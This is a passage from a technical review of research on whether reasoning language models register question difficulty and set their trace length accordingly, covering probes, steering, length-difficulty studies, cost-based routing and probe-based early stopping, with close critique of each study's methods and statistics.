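The chosen heads clearly beat both controls in only two of the six cases, when pushing the DeepSeek and Llama models towards "easy". In Qwen, where Lee and colleagues first identified the heads, random heads lowered the estimate more than the chosen ones did. The evidence for a few specialised heads is therefore weak. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) found that difficulty could be read at every layer but was spread over many directions, which fits a diffuse signal better.

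Lee and colleagues also tested the probe against entropy, which Zhang and colleagues had taken as a sign of self-doubt. The probe's correlation with human difficulty was 0.82 to 0.87 in the three models, compared with 0.18 to 0.60 for the entropy of the first token. The two measures often diverged within a response. The probe's estimate rose at numerals, where entropy was mostly near zero because the model assigned a high probability to one digit.

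The probe and entropy overlap more than this suggests. When Lee and colleagues controlled for entropy, question length and topic together, the probe's correlation with difficulty fell to 0.43 in the DeepSeek model, 0.29 in Llama and 0.10 in Qwen. In Qwen, those three features account for nearly all of the original correlation.

They also tracked the estimate while Qwen wrote its answers. It barely changed at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through, and dropped only at the end. The probe seems to capture how hard the question was at the start but little about how much work remains, which is the information a model would need in order to stop.

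### Difficulty or the look of competition mathematics

Zhang and colleagues trained their probe on a much cruder contrast. For the easy class they took one English and one Chinese question from each of S1-Bench's 28 types, 56 in all. The hard class was an equal number of AIME 2025 problems, with the Chinese ones translated from English. The probe read the final layer at the last token of the question in two distilled DeepSeek models. Zhang and colleagues then applied it, without retraining, to the five difficulty levels of MATH500 and counted the share of questions that it classed as difficult:

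| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 46.5% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 79.7% | 92.5% |
| 7 billion parameters | 27.9% | 43.3% | 60.9% | 81.3% | 91.1% |

The rise is steady, although MATH500 has only 43 questions at level 1, so 27.9% is 12 questions.

The two training classes differ in much more than difficulty. S1-Bench questions average 14 tokens and many have nothing to do with mathematics, while AIME problems are long and full of notation. The probe might have learned only to recognise competition mathematics. In that case it should have classed nearly every MATH500 question as difficult, and the 7-billion-parameter model's probe did not. But a probe that measured only how closely a question resembles an AIME problem would produce the same rise if harder MATH500 questions tend to have longer statements and more conditions.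 Zhang and colleagues report no baseline based on length or words, so their experiment can't show whether the probe detects difficulty or resemblance to AIME problems.

Questions whose style doesn't match their difficulty could show whether a probe detects difficulty or only style. "Let $a$ and $b$ be positive integers with $a=2$ and $b=3$. Find $a+b$" reads like a contest problem but is trivial. "What is the 2,000th prime number?" is short and plain but laborious to answer without a computer. A probe that detects difficulty should rank the second question as harder than the first.

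Lee and colleagues trained their probes only on competition problems, so the probes couldn't separate easy from hard by the general look of competition mathematics. Without retraining, the probes' estimates correlated with difficulty on MATH500 at 0.47 for Qwen, 0.41 for Llama and 0.25 for the distilled DeepSeek model. Averaging the correlations within each of the seven subjects gave similar figures, so subject matter doesn't explain them. Some of the signal is therefore about difficulty and carries over to new questions, but these correlations are far weaker than the 0.82 to 0.87 on the original dataset. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, surface features explained about half the variance in a difficulty probe's estimates. A word-count baseline nearly matched that probe on the labelled test questions and fell well behind only on 497 unlabelled problems.

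### The first tokens of the trace

Researchers can also probe hidden states after the trace has begun. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) used such probes to predict whether the final answer would be correct, long before the trace reached any answer. David ran Qwen3-8B and a conventional Llama model on 750 easy mathematics problems (levels 1 and 2) and 750 hard ones (levels 4 and 5), and fitted probes after 4, 8, 16 and more tokens, up to 512.

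After four tokens, the probe reached an average AUC of 0.84. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. A baseline that combined entropy and length reached at most 0.59 after eight tokens.

Most of that early success could come from the question's difficulty. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a predictor given only a problem's group would reach an AUC of about 0.77. Within the groups, David's probe reached 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones, so it picks up more than the group label, though each group still mixes two difficulty levels. The first four tokens of a trace are usually a stock opening, and the probe is probably picking up information about the question from them.

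David stopped every response at 512 tokens, which cut off 566 of the 1,500. A response cut off there rarely contains a final answer, so "correct" partly means "finished within 512 tokens". The probe may therefore be predicting length as much as correctness.

The probe's accuracy declined at later positions. David attributes the decline to selection rather than a fading signal. Easy questions finish early and leave the sample, so the remaining mix is harder at token 256 than at token 4. Within each difficulty group, accuracy stayed nearly constant.

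Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, looked for early signs that a reasoning trace would never end. They ran DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model on 200 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, with a limit of 10,000 tokens. The model finished its trace on 56.5% of the problems and got 96.5% of those right. On the other 43.5% it ran to the limit, and its accuracy was 11.5%. The model always chose the most probable token, a setting that DeepSeek advises against because it can cause repetition, so the share of unfinished traces may be higher than in normal use.

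Problem difficulty explained little of the variation in whether a reasoning trace ended. AIME problems get harder from 1 to 15, but the problem number accounted for less than 19% of the variance. Some traces never ended even on problems 1 to 5.

Probes predicted the outcome only weakly. After 50 tokens, a probe of the hidden states had an AUC of 0.615, against 0.541 for a baseline built from entropy and repetition in the text. The probe beat the baseline at eight of nine positions, but a test across all nine was not significant at the usual threshold ($p = 0.063$). Oladri and colleagues also replaced any AUC below 0.5 with one minus its value, which makes even a worthless probe look slightly better than chance. It remains unclear whether the hidden states contain information about the outcome that early.

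### Whether the model uses the signal

A successful probe shows that information is present in the hidden states, but not that it affects the probability of the end-of-thinking token. To test that, researchers have to change the signal and see what happens to the trace. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction $v$, such as the probe's weights, to the hidden states while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

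If the model uses $v$ to set the length of its reasoning, a stronger push towards "easy" should steadily shorten the traces, and the answers should still make sense. A push of the same size in a random direction should not shorten them. Researchers can also remove $v$ and check whether length still follows difficulty, or copy the hidden states from an easy question into a run on a hard one.

Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along its difficulty probe towards "easy", which shortened responses, raised accuracy on MATH500 and led the model to write more Python code. In their example, the unsteered model repeated the fragment "legitim" until it hit the length limit, while the steered model reached the correct answer, 64. Much of the reduction in length may therefore come from preventing breakdowns like this. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is also not a reasoning model, so the experiment provides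 little evidence about why reasoning traces continue after reaching an answer.

The head experiments by Lee and colleagues did not change response length in a consistent direction. In the first tests, pushing Qwen towards "hard" shortened its responses by 3% to 15%, which they interpret as the model giving up early. In the revised tests, pushing the Llama model towards "hard" added 267 tokens. In the distilled DeepSeek model, the only reasoning model of the three, pushing in either direction gave shorter responses than making the same change to heads of similar strength.

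The strongest positive result comes from Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who measured trace length under steering in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*. They averaged the hidden states at the start of the trace for each MATH level, subtracted the level 1 average from the others, and found that the four directions were almost identical. They then added multiples of the mean direction at every layer and token. Steering towards "easy" raised the score of the end-of-thinking token and shortened the trace, but didn't change the length of the final answer. Asked for $1-2+3-\dots-100$, a distilled 32-billion-parameter model wrote 2,253 tokens without steering and a short paragraph with it. On level 1 questions from MATH500 and a sample of general-knowledge questions, a suitable amount of steering shortened the trace substantially without lowering accuracy.

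Strong pushes did damage. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the strongest push towards "easy" cut the same model's traces from 5,881 tokens to 266 and its accuracy from 55.8% to 17.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing. In a 14-billion-parameter model, pushing towards "hard" also shortened GPQA traces, from 6,366 tokens to 5,137. Sheng and colleagues also don't report results for a random push of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the effect is specific to difficulty.

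Two later experiments found that steering a model's hidden states had no effect on reasoning length. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) steered along a difficulty probe's weights at nine strengths, then repeated this with a random direction and a direction at right angles to the probe's. Trace length stayed within 5% throughout, at around 40,000 tokens. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* specified its test in advance and shifted a Qwen model's hidden states for the question by two standard deviations at one layer. The shift carried through to later layers, where it changed the probe's estimates, but the reasoning stayed the same length.

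These results can all be true because the experiments steered the models in different ways. A probe's weights are the combination that best predicts the labels, and the model may not use that combination. Sheng and colleagues used the average difference between hard and easy questions, which includes differences other than difficulty. They also applied it to every token of the trace, so it could affect each decision to stop, whereas the Qwen test changed only the question's hidden states. Directions unrelated to difficulty can shorten responses too. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that steering along a confidence direction cut response length by 8.4% to 20.0% but reduced accuracy on harder datasets. Steering can therefore shorten traces, but there is only weak evidence that models use the difficulty signal found by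 probes to set trace length. A fairer comparison would apply the probe's weights, the average difference and a random direction to the same model, at the same layers and tokens, and measure trace length on easy and hard questions separately.

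## Whether reasoning length follows difficulty

Models write longer reasoning traces for harder questions, but they write far too much on easy ones. Suppose three questions need 20, 200 and 2,000 tokens of reasoning, and a model writes 700, 900 and 2,500. The rank correlation between length and difficulty is 1, but the first trace is 35 times as long as it needs to be. S1-Bench covers only easy questions. Studies that include harder questions show how consistently length increases with difficulty, and whether traces for the hardest questions are sometimes too short.

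### Difficulty counted in steps

In *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) controlled the difficulty of questions by varying the number of steps, $N$, from 1 to 30. They wrote 40 templates in mathematics, science, language and code, each of which applies a rule $N$ times. One template, for example, repeatedly rotates a string of letters and swaps its vowels. For each of ten models, they averaged trace length over the 40 questions at each $N$ and calculated the rank correlation between this average and $N$. The correlation was at least 0.967 for nine models. It was 0.875 for DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose traces on the language questions tended to get shorter as $N$ increased.

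These correlations are so high partly because averaging over 40 questions removes most of the noise. The tasks also have to be solved one step at a time, so a trace that includes every step must get longer as $N$ grows. A model could therefore produce these correlations without estimating difficulty.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues also argued that reasoning length should add up. If two questions have nothing in common, a prompt that asks both should get a trace about as long as the two separate traces together. They made 250 pairs from MATH500, each joining questions from different subjects, and measured how far the models missed this target:

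$$\text{nMAD} = \frac{\sum \left|C(x_{12}) - (C(x_1)+C(x_2))\right|}{\sum \left(C(x_1)+C(x_2)\right)}$$

Here $C(x_1)$ and $C(x_2)$ are the average trace lengths for the separate questions, and $C(x_{12})$ is the average for the pair. The ten models scored between 0.32 and 0.53, so their trace lengths for pairs were typically off by a third to a half of the expected length. Most pairs got less reasoning than their parts. For example, the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 2,177 tokens on a counting problem and 3,547 on a polynomial, and was right every time. When asked both at once, it averaged 732 tokens and was right a quarter of the time.

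Some of the shortfall may be harmless, because a model needs only one opening and perhaps one round of checking for two questions, but that can't explain a drop in accuracy from 100% to 25%. Fine-tuning this model on correct traces whose lengths did add up raised its average accuracy over six benchmarks from 47.6% to 52.4%, while randomly chosen correct traces raised it only to 49.3%.

The paper's opening example is much weaker evidence. DeepSeek-R1 used 525 tokens to add the numbers from 1 to 10 and 1,197 to square 55, but only 817 to do both steps in one problem. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* reported this as a general finding, although nearly every model in the step-counting test did the opposite. The example's accuracy figures, 75%, 38% and 50%, are all multiples of one-eighth after rounding, so it probably rests on eight attempts per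 question, and the gap between 38% and 50% would be a single answer. A 38% success rate on 55 squared is implausibly low for the full DeepSeek-R1. The example may come from a distilled model, like all the DeepSeek models in the paper's main tests.

Length might also follow the number of steps only on familiar kinds of problem. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested this with a small language model they trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a log of the path-finding algorithm A* searching it, and the resulting path. The number of operations A* performs measures difficulty exactly, and a model that imitated A* perfectly would write a trace of exactly the right length.

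On 1,000 new mazes from the generator used in training, the model found a valid path 80% of the time, and its trace lengths roughly followed those of A*. This relationship disappeared on mazes from a generator with a different style. The model solved five of 100 grids without walls, and on some of the easiest it wrote until it reached the 32,000-token limit. Palod and colleagues conclude that length depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data, and that its difficulty matters little.

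The experiment does not support a conclusion that broad. This model learned one procedure on one kind of maze, whereas ordinary reasoning models are trained on varied text and then rewarded for correct answers. It also could not do the wall-free task, so the length of its failed attempts is weak evidence of how a competent model allocates tokens. An empty grid is also not necessarily easy for A*, which ranks each cell by the distance travelled so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining. With no walls, every cell in the rectangle between start and goal gets the same total, so A* may search much of the grid unless it breaks these ties well. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that a correlation measured on standard mathematics benchmarks will hold for unfamiliar questions.

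### Questions that one model always gets right

Ordinary benchmark questions have no step count, and comparing them makes it hard to separate cause from effect. A hard question can make a trace long, but a long trace can also contain more mistakes, which make the question look hard. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey et al., 2025) addressed this by comparing questions that a model never got wrong.

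Two 1.5-billion-parameter models answered each question ten times, using up to 8,000 tokens per response. The models were DeepSeek's distilled model and DeepScaleR, a version of it with further reinforcement learning. A question was easy for a model if all ten responses were right and hard if all ten were wrong. The shared-easy set contains the questions that were easy for both models, and each model's advantage set contains those that were easy for it but not for the other. A model has a perfect record on both its advantage set and the shared-easy set, but the other model's failures suggest that the advantage set is harder.

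These are the average lengths on the MATH benchmark:

| Questions | DeepScaleR | Distilled DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Both models always right | 1,691 | 2,323 |
| Only DeepScaleR always right | 2,833 | 4,012 |
| Only distilled DeepSeek always right | 2,962 | 3,126 |
| Both models always wrong | 5,846 | 6,500 |
| Only DeepScaleR always wrong | 5,240 | 5,412 |
| Only distilled DeepSeek always wrong | 6,646 | 7,387 |

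DeepScaleR wrote 68% more on its advantage set than on the shared-easy set, and the distilled DeepSeek model wrote 35% more. Length therefore rose with difficulty even among questions that a model answered correctly every time. The result was weaker on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. DeepScaleR's traces grew from 1,015 tokens to 1,349, but the distilled model's were slightly shorter on its advantage set, a difference that could be due to chance.

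Reasoning length stops following difficulty among the hardest questions. Questions that both models always got wrong should be harder than those that only one always got wrong, so they should get longer traces. On MATH, their traces were longer than those for questions that only DeepScaleR always got wrong, but shorter than those for questions that only the distilled model always got wrong. Su and colleagues also found that average length usually rose and then fell as accuracy increased, so the longest traces belonged to questions that the models sometimes solved. They describe the shorter traces on questions beyond a model's ability as underthinking, meaning that the model stops too soon.

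The limit of 8,000 tokens makes these figures hard to interpret. With an average of 7,387, many responses must have reached the limit or come close to it, and their natural length is unknown. As in David's experiment, cut-off responses usually count as wrong, which here also makes wrong answers look longer. A short trace may also be a sensible use of tokens on a question that the model cannot solve. Showing underthinking would have required making the models continue and finding that they got more answers right.

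Su and colleagues found better evidence of waste by training both models to prefer the shorter of two responses to the same question, whether or not it was correct. Total length fell by roughly 30% to 60% with little loss of accuracy. Most of the reduction came from wrong answers, but correct answers also became 10% to 25% shorter.

### Human difficulty and the model's own chance of failing

If length follows difficulty, it could follow human difficulty, model difficulty, or both. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared the two on the same AMC competition questions, using gpt-oss-20b, which lets users choose low, medium or high reasoning effort. At each setting they trained one probe to predict human difficulty and another to predict the model's success rate. The table shows rank correlations for the probes and for the word-count baseline, along with the share of AMC questions on which the most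 common of the model's five answers was right:

| Effort | AMC accuracy | Probe, human difficulty | Probe, model difficulty | Words only, model difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60.3% | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Medium | 77.8% | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| High | 83.7% | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The signal for human difficulty hardly changed, while the signal for model difficulty fell from 0.58 to 0.40. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes a model's chance of success harder to read from its hidden states. This seems plausible, since a model that reasons longer has more opportunity to depart from what its hidden states indicated at the start.

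However, part of the fall probably comes from how success was measured. With five attempts per question, the measured success rate can take only six values. At high effort, most questions must be at or near the highest value, where differences between them are largely luck, so no predictor can rank them well. The results for the word baseline support this explanation, because it has no access to hidden states but lost 40% of its correlation, compared with 31% for the probe.

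The paper also tests how well a probe predicts whether the majority answer will be right. Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, the probe's AUC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. Most of that fall comes from AIME 2025, which has 30 problems. At high effort the model failed only two of them, so the AUC depends on how the probe ranked those two. Without AIME, the average falls only from about 0.81 to 0.77. On the 5,000 MATH test questions, the AUC was 0.848 at low effort and 0.855 at high effort.

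Lugoloobi and colleagues then grouped the AMC questions by the length of the model's output. At every effort setting, questions with longer outputs were harder for people, and the model solved them less often. Both relationships became stronger as effort rose. They interpret this to mean that length reflects how hard a question is for people rather than the model's own chance of failing, and say the model uses more tokens on questions people find hard even when it can solve them easily.

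The second relationship contradicts the first half of that interpretation. If outputs get longer as success falls, length does track the chance of failing. Questions that are hard for students also tend to be hard for the model, so a length that depended on either kind of difficulty would correlate with both. Separating them would take a regression with both in it:

$$\log L_q = \alpha + \beta\, b_q + \gamma\,(1-\hat{s}_q) + \varepsilon_q$$

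Here $L_q$ is the output length for question $q$, $b_q$ is its human difficulty, $1-\hat{s}_q$ is the model's measured failure rate, and $\varepsilon_q$ is whatever the other terms don't explain. The researchers' claim requires $\beta$ to be positive and $\gamma$ to be close to zero, but they do not report such a test. With five attempts per question, even this regression would be biased towards their claim, because random error in $\hat{s}_q$ would pull $\gamma$ towards zero and $\beta$ would absorb some of the lost effect. A simpler check would take only the questions the model gets right in, say, 50 out of 50 attempts and see whether length still rises with human difficulty.

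Su and colleagues' advantage sets come close to that check and give the claim some support, since length rose with difficulty among questions the model answered correctly ten times out of ten. But a perfect score on ten attempts is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 26%, so the model may still have been more likely to fail on the advantage sets than on the shared-easy set. Su and colleagues also measured difficulty by another model's failures rather than by people's results.

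It is also unclear whether more effort strengthens the link between reasoning length and human difficulty. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) compared trace lengths with human response times on six reasoning tasks, using gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Trace lengths matched response times about equally well at all three effort settings. This result and the AMC result can both be right, because response time and exam difficulty are different measures, but the difference makes it risky to generalise from the AMC questions.

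### Choosing the effort from outside

Even an imperfect signal can be useful if something other than the model acts on it. Lugoloobi and colleagues built a router, a program that decides which model should answer each question. It chose among five options: gpt-oss-20b at each effort level, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, and a conventional mathematics model of the same size, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For question $x$ it picked the option $i$ with the highest value of

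$$\hat{p}_i(x) - \lambda\,\hat{c}_i,$$

where $\hat{p}_i(x)$ is the success probability that the probe for that option predicts, $\hat{c}_i$ is the option's average cost scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. Each probe needs only one pass over the prompt, which is cheap compared with generating an answer.

On the MATH test set, the costs at commercial prices were:

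| Option | Accuracy | Cost in US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.7% | 3.28 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 86.6% | 4.00 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 91.4% | 11.78 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 92.0% | 40.00 |
| Router, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 92.1% | 12.56 |
| Router with perfect predictions | 95.7% | 6.44 |

The router matched the accuracy of high effort for about 70% less money. It sent 40% of the questions to the conventional model and only 1% to high effort. Using medium effort for every question would have saved about as much, with accuracy 0.6 percentage points lower than high effort. The 70% saving is therefore due more to how little high effort adds on MATH than to the probes. The router gained 0.7 points over medium effort for slightly more money.

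Results on other benchmarks depended on how much extra reasoning improved accuracy. On AIME 2025, where accuracy ranged from 10% for the conventional model to 93.3% for high effort, the router matched high effort at about a third less cost, though with only 30 problems this is a rough figure. On GSM8K, the conventional model was as accurate as gpt-oss-20b at high effort, at about a fifth of the cost, and the router had little advantage over always using the conventional model. In the MATH table, routing with perfect predictions of success is 3.6 points more accurate than the actual router at about half the cost, so better predictions would help.

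### Failed attempts and successful ones

The studies above mostly compare different questions. Whether the longer of two attempts at the same question tends to succeed is a separate matter.

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) reports that the length of a model's trace predicts how long people take to answer, both across questions within a task and across tasks. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalyses their data and distinguishes difficulty registration from deliberation allocation. Registration means that harder questions get more time or tokens. Allocation is how further work is spread once a question has proved difficult, and in particular whether the long attempts are the ones that succeed.

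Wang's main test used H-ARC, a set of 400 visual puzzles with 4,091 human attempts. Solvers work out a rule from example grids and draw the grid it produces. Six reasoning models made 1,637 scored attempts. Across puzzles, trace length correlated weakly with human response time, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30 in the five models with enough data. For DeepSeek-V3, a conventional model, the correlation between output length and human response time was −0.05.

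To study allocation, Wang needed to remove the effect of the puzzles themselves, since hard ones take longer and also fail more often. An item fixed-effects regression does this by giving every puzzle its own constant:

$$\log t_i = \alpha + \beta c_i + \beta_M (c_i \times M_i) + \delta_{\text{agent}} + \gamma_{\text{item}} + \varepsilon_i$$

For attempt $i$, $t_i$ is the time in seconds for a person or the trace length in tokens for a model, $c_i$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and $M_i$ is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. The term $\gamma_{\text{item}}$ accounts for how slow each puzzle is for everyone, and $\delta_{\text{agent}}$ accounts for differences between agents, including the difference between seconds and tokens. The coefficient $\beta$ is therefore the difference between people's right and wrong attempts at the same puzzle, and the interaction $\beta_M$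 is how much the models' difference departs from it.

The interaction was −0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.81 to −0.50. In separate regressions for people and models, successful human attempts took about 27% longer than failed ones at the same puzzle, whereas the models' failed attempts were about 31% longer than their successful ones. Wang attributes the human pattern to people often giving up early. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79. Controlling for the number of edits halved the difference between success and failure. Some of that difference may arise because a correct answer requires a complete grid, while a wrong one can be a quick guess.

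Failed model traces also differed in wording from successful ones of comparable length. On H-ARC, they contained 0.43 more phrases such as "wait" and "hmm" per 1,000 characters. On a second task, which Wang calls Cortes after the study it comes from, they repeated more of their own five-word sequences.

The results are much less clear on Cortes, a set of yes-or-no questions about relations between things. The joint regression gave an interaction of −0.97, larger than on H-ARC, but in the separate regressions successful attempts were longer for both people and models, with slopes of +0.42 and +0.31. Each model also made only five to eight errors. The change of sign suggests a problem with the joint regression, which assumes that a question that takes people 50% longer also makes traces 50% longer. If trace length rises more steeply with difficulty than human time does, $\gamma_{\text{item}}$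 removes too little of the effect of difficulty from the models' lengths. Because models fail hard questions more often, the remaining effect makes their failures look longer. Wang's interaction of −0.66 on H-ARC may be inflated in the same way, and the gap between the separate slopes, about −0.51, is a safer estimate. On a third task, INTUIT, which uses short stories about physical and social situations, the separate slopes again had opposite signs, though the human one was not statistically significant.

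A more serious limit is that the data contain only one response per model and question, so the regression for models compares different models on the same puzzle. If a puzzle is harder for one model than for the others, that model may write more and fail because of the difficulty, not because it persisted with an attempt that was going badly. Similarly, the human data don't identify the participants, so the longer successful attempts may belong to more careful people.

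Su and colleagues sampled ten responses per question and ranked the responses to each question by length. Accuracy peaked among the four shortest and then declined. This agrees with Wang's result for models, although the 8,000-token limit again puts the longest responses at a disadvantage.

Wang uses a standard idea from decision theory to explain why a difficulty signal alone can't settle when to stop. Let $V(s_t)$ be the value of stopping with the best answer available after $t$ units of reasoning, and let $\kappa$ be the cost of one more unit. Continuing is worthwhile if

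$$\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\mid s_t]-\kappa > 0.$$

Question difficulty affects this condition only through the improvement that another step is likely to bring. That improvement can be as small on a hard question the model will never solve as on an easy one it has already answered. A model whose trace length followed difficulty perfectly could therefore still waste most of its tokens on these two kinds of question.

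Wang proposes measuring how much longer reasoning improves accuracy by giving the same model the same question many times with randomly assigned token budgets, forcing an answer whenever the budget runs out, and recording accuracy at each budget. If accuracy levels off while unrestricted traces keep growing, the extra tokens are overthinking. If accuracy keeps rising, the long traces that end in wrong answers may be a side effect of reasoning at length, which helps on average.

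## Settled answers and stopping the reasoning from outside

A difficulty signal describes the question, but whether the model already has the answer depends on how far the trace has gone. On an easy question, the answer is usually available early, often before the trace begins. But a model can also reach the answer to a hard problem two-thirds of the way through the trace and then continue for thousands of tokens, which an estimate of the question's difficulty would not reveal. A stopping rule must therefore track what the model would answer at each point in the trace and predict whether further reasoning would change that answer.

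### Three ways to find the answer mid-trace

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer, correct or not, before its reasoning trace ends. It tested them on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, using multiple-choice questions with four options.

In one method, the forced answer, the researchers made the model answer immediately and recorded the probabilities it gave to A, B, C and D.

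Another method shows what someone could learn from the text of the trace alone. It gave a second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the question and the trace so far, and asked it to name the option the trace seemed to be heading towards. The prompt instructed it not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text did not yet favour an option.

The remaining method was a probe of the hidden states. An ordinary linear probe on a single token's hidden state predicted the final option only 32% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers therefore used an attention probe, which combines the hidden states of all the tokens so far. In its simplest form, it computes

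$$\hat{p}=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(W\sum_t a_t h_t\Big),\qquad a_t=\frac{e^{q^\top h_t}}{\sum_s e^{q^\top h_s}}$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state at token $t$, and $a_t$ is its weight. Training adjusts $q$, which determines the weights, and $W$, which turns the weighted average into scores for the four options. Boppana and colleagues trained the probes on randomly shortened traces. On new questions, the best probe for DeepSeek-R1 averaged 88% accuracy across all positions in the trace.

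### Where the words lag behind the answer

The training questions came from MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge in 57 subjects. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer predicted the final choice well from the start of the trace, while the reader needed much more of the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, all three methods were much less accurate at the start and improved gradually.

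Boppana and colleagues measured the difference by fitting a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the trace, then calculating how far the slopes of the probe's and reader's curves differed on average. A value near zero means the two gained information at the same rate. A large value usually means the probe could already identify the answer while the reader's accuracy was still rising.

| Model and test | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
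|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Reasoning has been called "performative" when a model keeps writing as if working out an answer that its hidden states already give with high confidence. By this measure, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was largely performative on MMLU and hardly at all on the harder GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was weaker for gpt-oss-120b, whose reasoning was about half as performative on GPQA-Diamond as on MMLU.

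The two tests differ in more than difficulty. Most MMLU questions test recall of a fact, whereas GPQA-Diamond questions usually need several steps of reasoning, so the gap between probe and reader might depend on the type of question rather than its difficulty. Comparing models of different sizes on the same MMLU questions avoids this problem. The smaller distilled DeepSeek models, for which the questions are harder, had smaller gaps, particularly in the first half of the trace. But their probes were also less accurate, at 55% to 73%, and a less accurate probe narrows the gap by itself.

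The reader's instructions to reply "N/A" rather than guess early probably widened the gap too. But the instructions were the same for both tests, so they can't explain why DeepSeek-R1's gap almost vanished on GPQA-Diamond.

The probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU traces (41%) and 124 of gpt-oss-120b's 514. On one question, about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave option B over 90% confidence from the first step, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

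Boppana and colleagues also had Gemini mark the points in each trace where the model backtracked, reconsidered or stated a new insight. In DeepSeek-R1's confident traces, these turns occurred in about 2.0% of steps, compared with 4.5% in the others. The rates for gpt-oss-120b were 5.3% and 9.6%. The turns were thus about twice as common in less confident traces, which is weaker than the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's confidence shifts greatly. The difference still suggests that backtracking is more than a habit of style, since a habit would appear at similar rates in both groups.

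The timing of the reconsiderations is less clear. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, they were twice as likely in the ten steps after a sharp change in the probe's confidence as elsewhere. The pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond, and in gpt-oss-120b the reconsiderations tended to come before the changes. The results also varied with the window length and the size of change that counted as sharp.

The probe can also be used to stop the trace once its confidence passes a threshold, with its prediction taken as the answer. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, a 95% threshold saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. The abstract reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond but gives no thresholds, so the figures above are easier to interpret. Boppana and colleagues read the figures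 with thresholds off curves for the test questions, so a user who had to choose a threshold in advance might do worse. This version of the rule works only for multiple-choice questions, because the probe can output only one of four letters.

A probe can still reach high confidence too early. One MMLU question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe's confidence in an answer that was right for Python 2 rose to 90% as the model worked through the options. At step 38, the model noted the difference between the versions and changed its answer. Stopping the reasoning at 90% confidence would have prevented this correction.

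### Correct answers that later reasoning overwrites

Further reasoning can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one, which Caldarella and colleagues call harmful overthinking. In these cases, the model answers correctly if its reasoning is cut off at some point, but wrongly if it finishes. If the final answer is still correct, the extra text is verbose overthinking, which only wastes tokens.

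They estimated the loss by comparing each model's normal accuracy with its accuracy if it had stopped at the first correct forced answer. The difference between the two is exactly the harmful overthinking rate, $H$:

$$\text{accuracy with perfect stopping}=\text{normal accuracy}+H$$

| Model and test | Normal accuracy | Harmful overthinking | Accuracy with perfect stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
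| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 20.3% | 84.7% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 33.3% | 72.2% |

These figures exaggerate what a real stopping rule could gain, because a lucky guess at any cut counts as a solution. On a test with four options, five independent random guesses would include the right answer 76% of the time. Lucky guesses are much less likely on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but the AIME sample may be very small. All of Qwen3's AIME percentages are rounded twelfths, and one run over the 30 problems cannot produce a score of 58.3%.

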